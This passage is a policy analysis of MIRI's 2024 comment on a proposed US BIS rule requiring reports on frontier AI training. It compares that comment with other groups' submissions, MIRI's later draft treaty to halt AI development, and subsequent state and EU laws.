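On 9 September 2024, two days before BIS published its proposal, MIRI told NIST that evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) might be too uncertain to guide action and could remain so for the foreseeable future. It warned that they could create a false sense of security. On 11 October, it asked BIS to collect the results of such tests.

The two positions are compatible if officials treat good and bad results differently. A model that finds and exploits a serious software flaw clearly has that ability, but a model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. MIRI had told NIST that easy tests and poor methods could hide a model's abilities. BIS could therefore use test results as warnings but not as proof of safety. It could also use them to check the accuracy of companies' earlier forecasts. MIRI had asked NIST to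 recommend that developers keep a similar record of their predictions.

MIRI did not explain any of this to BIS. In its 31 questions, it did not ask how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, and it did not warn in the letter against treating a model's failure on a test as reassurance. Barnett and Scher later listed ways a company could understate danger: putting little effort into tests, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, skipping relevant tests, or not reporting important results. BIS would have needed to ask follow-up questions about all four.

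Unreliable tests are a bigger problem for an off switch than for a reporting rule, because someone has to decide when to use the switch. Barnett and Scher recognise that false alarms could be costly and that acting too late could be fatal. By November 2025 the team had proposed avoiding this problem with strict limits on computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting model could do, but that nobody could confidently predict this beforehand.

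### From reporting to a draft treaty

The 2025 research agenda shows where the BIS rule stood in the team's thinking. Barnett and Scher describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries build the ability to stop AI development together, and eventually use it.
- **US national project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide.
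- **Light touch:** companies keep developing AI with little government involvement, much as they do now.
- **Threat of sabotage:** countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them.

The team rates the risk of losing control of AI as low in the first scenario, medium in the last and high in the other two. It cites the BIS letter under the light-touch scenario, as one of several attempts to steer regulations already in development. The team therefore saw the rule as an improvement to a situation it considered extremely unsafe.

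In the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce a halt. Scher and colleagues expected the halt to last for decades if necessary. The draft includes much stronger versions of many of the ideas in the BIS letter.

| | Proposed BIS rule | MIRI's letter | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | report above 10^26 operations | update the threshold regularly | approval needed above 10^22, ban above 10^24 |
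| Timing | quarterly | also promptly after unplanned decisions | before training starts |
| Clusters | report above 10^20 operations per second | also report chips, customers, power and use | monitored facilities only, above about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second |
| Stopping a run | no power to do so | report shutdown procedures | international body can order a pause |
| New training methods | no separate topic | report unpublished breakthroughs | approved methods only, in runs above 10^22 |

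Scher and colleagues set the threshold for oversight of training runs 10,000 times lower than the proposed rule does, and the threshold for clusters about 6,300 times lower. Their cluster limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, but could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about 18 days. The cap on unmonitored clusters would therefore make a banned run impractically slow, but would do little to stop someone from doing a smaller run without the required approval.

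Some details that seemed excessive in a reporting rule would also be useful under the agreement. Scher and colleagues would locate chips partly through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records and power consumption, and MIRI had wanted BIS to collect similar information. Inspectors would first determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, and MIRI had asked BIS for the same breakdown. The coalition would check compliance with research limits partly by interviewing researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A list of staff who had left AI companies would help a government identify some of these people, though MIRI did not give BIS this reason for requesting one.

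The largest addition is a ban on some research. MIRI had told BIS that better algorithms could make a fixed threshold obsolete. Scher and colleagues use the same estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, and conclude that governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, eventually including consumer computers. They consider that undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would restrict the research that produces better algorithms.

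Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures and steps to build confidence between countries. A reporting rule like BIS's would suit that first stage, although it would give other countries no access to the reports. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still wrote that the political will did not exist when they published the proposal in conference proceedings that July.

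MIRI's order of preference was the same in 2026 as in 2024. MIRI's *Summary* of the research agenda, which describes the situation as of April 2026, calls a global halt the only sufficient response and the off switch the place to start if a halt is not politically feasible. In May, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement repeated the warning that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

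MIRI has been less supportive of the off switch elsewhere. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises countries against smaller steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open, because MIRI considers the situation already out of hand. It adds that MIRI's Technical Governance Team is working on proposals for countries that prefer such steps. MIRI thus treats the off switch as a political compromise that a government willing to halt AI development should not settle for.

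### Objections to a halt

The most serious objection is to the premise that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% without a global pause. The commenter found MIRI's arguments too informal to test, and complained that MIRI rarely made new predictions about what would happen before a catastrophe. On this view, MIRI wanted to shut down a field that would probably bring great benefits, and lacked the evidence to justify doing so.

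Scher and colleagues reply that a halt does not require certainty, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They argue that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against disasters that are far smaller and far less likely. The commenter's estimate of less than 20% does not rule out a 10% risk. But the reply works only if 10% is a credible estimate, and the commenter had complained that MIRI did not show how to test such numbers. Scher and colleagues also accept that a halt would forgo some of AI's benefits, but they do not estimate how large those benefits would be.

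The case for an off switch depends less on this dispute. Barnett and Scher point out that building the switch does not stop AI development, and the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Someone who rejects MIRI's forecast could still want the government to know where the largest clusters are.

A government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the current course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence could arrive soon.

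Other critics argue that countries outside an agreement would race ahead. The team replied in a post on the forum LessWrong that not every country has to join. MIRI argues that a coalition could detect and deter violations if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This holds only while dangerous AI requires large amounts of specialised hardware, and Scher and colleagues warn that new methods could remove that requirement if governments wait.

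## How others answered, and what became of the rule

MIRI was one of several nonprofits that supported the proposed rule and asked BIS to collect more information. Trade associations accepted reporting but wanted less of it, and a libertarian group asked BIS to withdraw the rule. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, found that none of the leading AI companies that commented objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for half-yearly reports, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe, reliable AI remained available. That limit might have ruled out MIRI's intended use, which was to help prevent or halt dangerous AI development.

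### Supporters who wanted more

Many supporters shared MIRI's worry about events between quarterly reports but proposed different triggers for an early report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) for notice within one week when a company discovers a dangerous capability that it could not reasonably have expected from its planned work. Palisade Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent implications for national defence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also recommended ad hoc reports in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

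In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth organisation Encode Justice preferred to let BIS question a developer in the two weeks before or after a large training run began, and in the two weeks before a model's release. It cited a news report that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model, which the team judged unsafe after the release. Under the quarterly schedule, BIS might not have heard of this for two and a half months.

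MIRI's main example, an unexpected decision to train above the threshold, would be the easiest of these triggers to enforce because it depends on a number. But it would miss a model that turned out more capable than its developer had planned. The Future of Life Institute and Palisade Research proposed triggers meant to cover that case, but these would rely on the company to recognise it.

The same two groups and IAPS also wanted BIS to hear from people other than company management. Palisade Research proposed an anonymous channel for employees, ideally with protection against retaliation, and quarterly interviews with staff BIS would pick from several teams. Companies would have to confirm that their non-disclosure agreements did not stop anyone from using the channel. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that such a channel would help even if a company reported honestly, since its researchers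 may disagree about what a test result means. MIRI proposed nothing similar and directed all its questions to the company, including the one about employees who had left, so BIS would have had little way to catch a misleading answer.

Two other groups were more precise than MIRI about testing. The Future of Life Institute asked for raw data, discarded results and anonymised profiles of the testers, including any financial ties to the developer. It gave the example of 100 biologists who find that a model makes building a weapon 10% easier on average. Ten of them might have found it 20% easier and another ten no easier, and the average would hide the ten who got the most dangerous help.

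METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, noticed that BIS had named four kinds of dangerous-capability test in its explanation of the rule but left them out of the regulatory text. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) proposed adding them. It also corrected a phrase about measures to "improve performance on these red-team tests", because a model that performs better on a test of how well it helps to make a biological weapon is more dangerous. METR then listed specific measures that BIS could request, such as the share of 40 professional-level hacking exercises that a model solves, and the results of staff surveys on how much faster they expect AI to progress in the next year. These would have been easier to compare across companies than answers to MIRI's requests to "provide details".

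The Future of Life Institute made the most extensive proposals on hardware. It wanted reports from chip makers on large sales, identity checks on domestic cloud customers, and a national registry of large clusters that would record individual chips. Chip sellers would at first rely on customers to report where the chips were. Within a year, the sellers would have to check locations by timing a signal's trip to the chip and back.

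It also suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better cluster threshold than 10^20, because a cluster of that speed could finish a 10^26-operation run in about three months. That estimate is rough, since such a cluster would need about 116 days at its theoretical maximum, and would have to be about three times as fast to finish in 91 days at 40% utilisation. Still, the lower threshold would cover clusters that can train a reportable model within a year but that the proposed rule would leave out.

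### What only MIRI asked for

Other groups asked for much of what MIRI wanted. The Future of Life Institute wanted chip inventories and customer checks, Palisade Research wanted companies' forecasts, and METR wanted BIS to use the RAND research institute's security levels to assess how well developers protect model weights.

MIRI was the only group to recommend that BIS ask how a company would shut down a cluster or a dangerous project, who could order the shutdown, and how often staff rehearsed it. It was also the only group to ask for information about unpublished breakthroughs in training, electricity contracts, and departing staff, and for a reporting interval tied to the length of training runs. MIRI proposed three tiers of secrecy, and IAPS made a similar but looser proposal that BIS write criteria for sharing reports and label the reports for particular recipients.

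MIRI's shutdown questions look less isolated alongside two other comments. The Future of Life Institute discussed chips that run only with a valid licence, which a regulator could revoke or allow to expire. That would let the government stop unapproved work, whereas MIRI asked only for information about companies' own means of shutting down. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, complained about a focus on "the concept of a 'pause' in development or deployment". SIIA (2024) raised this while discussing how companies should be able to answer survey questions, which suggests that BIS had already asked something about pausing in its January survey.

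### The objections to frequent reports

Three trade groups thought quarterly reporting was too frequent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year. CCIA (2024) also asked BIS to allow 60 days instead of 30 for answering the bureau's questions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the thresholds but not the schedule in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported both the schedule and the thresholds in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

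| | Routine reports | Thresholds | Protecting the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | quarterly, plus prompt reports | compute for now, with regular updates | three tiers of secrecy |
| Future of Life Institute | quarterly, plus one-week reports | perhaps 10^19 for clusters | not addressed |
| METR | not addressed | not addressed | end-to-end encryption, access controls |
| Center for AI Policy | quarterly | compute for now | encrypted file-sharing platform |
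| Encode Justice | quarterly, plus extra requests | compute for now, reviewed twice a year | not addressed |
| CCIA | once or twice a year | one method of counting compute | published security protocols, no plain email |
| SIIA | once or twice a year | one method of counting compute | isolated storage, no email |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | once a year | not addressed | exemption from public-records requests |
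| Center for Data Innovation | not addressed | performance instead of compute | not addressed |

The trade groups' best argument was that BIS had underestimated the work of reporting, which it put at about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. After consulting its members, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said a single report would involve the people who run the machines, build the models and test them, as well as lawyers and the staff who forecast customer demand. SIIA added that BIS might receive more material than it could use.

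None of the three offered its own figure. If BIS's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, each company would spend about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time jobs. The Center for AI Policy called compliance costs minimal next to the cost of developing large models, and that would be true even at the higher figure. SIIA's concern for start-ups was weak in 2024, when BIS expected only well-resourced companies to exceed the thresholds. The concern would have grown stronger if BIS had left the thresholds fixed while computing became cheaper.

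Annual reports would also have left a gap in the rule's forecasts. Companies would have notified BIS of their plans for the next six months, so a company that reported only on 15 April would never have had to disclose its plans for 15 October to the following April. Half-yearly reports would have avoided this gap, though BIS would usually have heard of a planned run once before it started instead of twice. Combined with the prompt reports MIRI proposed, they would probably have given BIS earlier warning of unplanned runs than the quarterly schedule alone, with less routine paperwork.

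The trade groups were right that parts of the text were unclear, and they asked whether a company would have to report the same cluster every quarter. The regulatory text covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster, which suggests that one report is enough. BIS also wrote in the Federal Register that companies with no changes could send a simple notification saying so. A sentence in the final rule could have settled the question.

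### The objections to compute thresholds

The Center for Data Innovation argued that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little risk, while smaller and better ones may pose more. MIRI had conceded much of this. The Center wanted BIS to decide who must report based on how well a model performs. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so BIS would have lost its advance notice of training runs. A performance threshold could cover models that the compute threshold misses, but BIS would still need the compute threshold for planned runs.

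The think tank also said that BIS should, for consistency, follow draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute (NIST AI 800-1), which assess risk by capability. METR instead wanted BIS to use the guidelines as a standard for the tests that companies report. Compute would still have determined which companies had to report, so the rule would still have given advance notice.

The Center for Data Innovation had a better case on open-source models. BIS wanted to know who owns and possesses a model's weights, but once a developer publishes them, anyone may hold a copy, so BIS would have needed a separate set of questions for these models. Informal groups of contributors in several countries might also struggle to say who should report. This is less of a problem than it seems for a training run of 10^26 operations, because somebody has to pay for and operate the machines.

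Encode Justice found another ambiguity in the lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which BIS had left for a separate survey. A model whose training data is 60% biological would count, but one whose data is 40% biological would not, even if it had twice as much training data in total and therefore a third more biological data.

### The objection to the legal basis

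The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the rule an abuse of emergency powers from the Korean War. It argued that AI was not an emergency, and objected that companies would have to keep reporting indefinitely. The history of section 705 gave its case some support. According to Bullock, presidents had mainly used the section for one-off studies of particular industries, including a study of AI in 1994. President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 that using it to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on business owners.

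Bullock's answer is based on the wording of the Act, since nothing in section 705 limits surveys to a single occasion or to emergencies. Congress has also defined national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock concluded that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would find it much harder to show that it was illegal. That seems right based on the text, though no court ever had to decide the question.

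The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly. A statute would have answered the legal objection and prevented a new president from ending the programme without Congress.

### The objection about leaks

Supporters and critics agreed most about security. BIS had proposed that companies send notifications by email. SIIA warned that even an encrypted attachment is exposed if the password arrives in a separate email and an intruder gets into the inbox. METR proposed end-to-end encryption, with BIS publishing one key and keeping the matching key secret. That protects messages in transit but not files that officials have decrypted, so BIS would still have needed the isolated storage that SIIA proposed.

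All three trade groups also asked BIS to clarify or guarantee that the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. BIS had already promised to treat all answers as confidential under section 705(d), so stating the exemption explicitly would have been a small step.

Theft was a harder problem, and CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to collect as little as possible because data it never collected could not be stolen from it. This is the strongest argument against MIRI's request for algorithmic secrets, and against the Future of Life Institute's request for raw data, which might include working instructions for a weapon. Where companies could not share the raw data, the Future of Life Institute would have accepted the range and distribution of results. MIRI relied on its highest tier of protection. It could have asked companies to report that they had made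 a breakthrough and how much compute it saved, without explaining the method, and BIS would still have learned most of what it needed to update the thresholds.

### BIS did not finish the rule

In October 2024 Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. BIS had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

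The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but BIS kept the power to do so. Its authority under the Defense Production Act came through a 2012 order, and it could have continued on that basis but did not. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR Part 702* ends at section 702.6, without the proposed section 702.7. A public tracker of federal rules still lists the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule, with no corresponding final rule. There is no sign of a formal withdrawal either, so BIS appears to have taken no further action on the proposal.

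BIS would have published its responses to comments with a final rule. Without one, nobody outside the government can tell which proposals BIS would have accepted. The lack of a final rule is not evidence that BIS rejected MIRI's requests or that the trade groups persuaded it to stop the rulemaking.

### Similar duties in later laws

Lawmakers elsewhere have imposed some of the duties MIRI wanted. The closest matches are in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and the governor and legislature agreed to model its final text largely on California's law.

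All three laws require prompt reports of serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours, and the EU requires reports "without undue delay". MIRI had also wanted prompt notice of unplanned training runs. Only the EU comes close to requiring this, by making developers notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that they will. California uses the same 10^26 threshold as BIS, but states that later fine-tuning counts towards it, which BIS had left unclear.

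None of these laws requires the owner of a large computing cluster to report it. California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This could include risks from AI that does AI research, but developers need not say how much their models speed up that research, which MIRI had wanted to know. The EU's act has no equivalent requirement.

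California and EU rules mostly leave out shutdown plans. Large developers in California must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they do not have to say how they would shut a model down or who could order it. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power BIS never sought, but companies do not have to rehearse a shutdown. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and makes large developers provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, much as the Future of Life Institute and Palisade Research had wanted.

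A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for early government access to new models. The White House accord of September is also voluntary, although it led to deadlines in December. Neither replaces the compulsory quarterly reports that BIS had proposed.

These similarities do not show that MIRI influenced the later rules. The EU adopted its AI Act before MIRI wrote to BIS, and several other groups asked for prompt reports when MIRI did.
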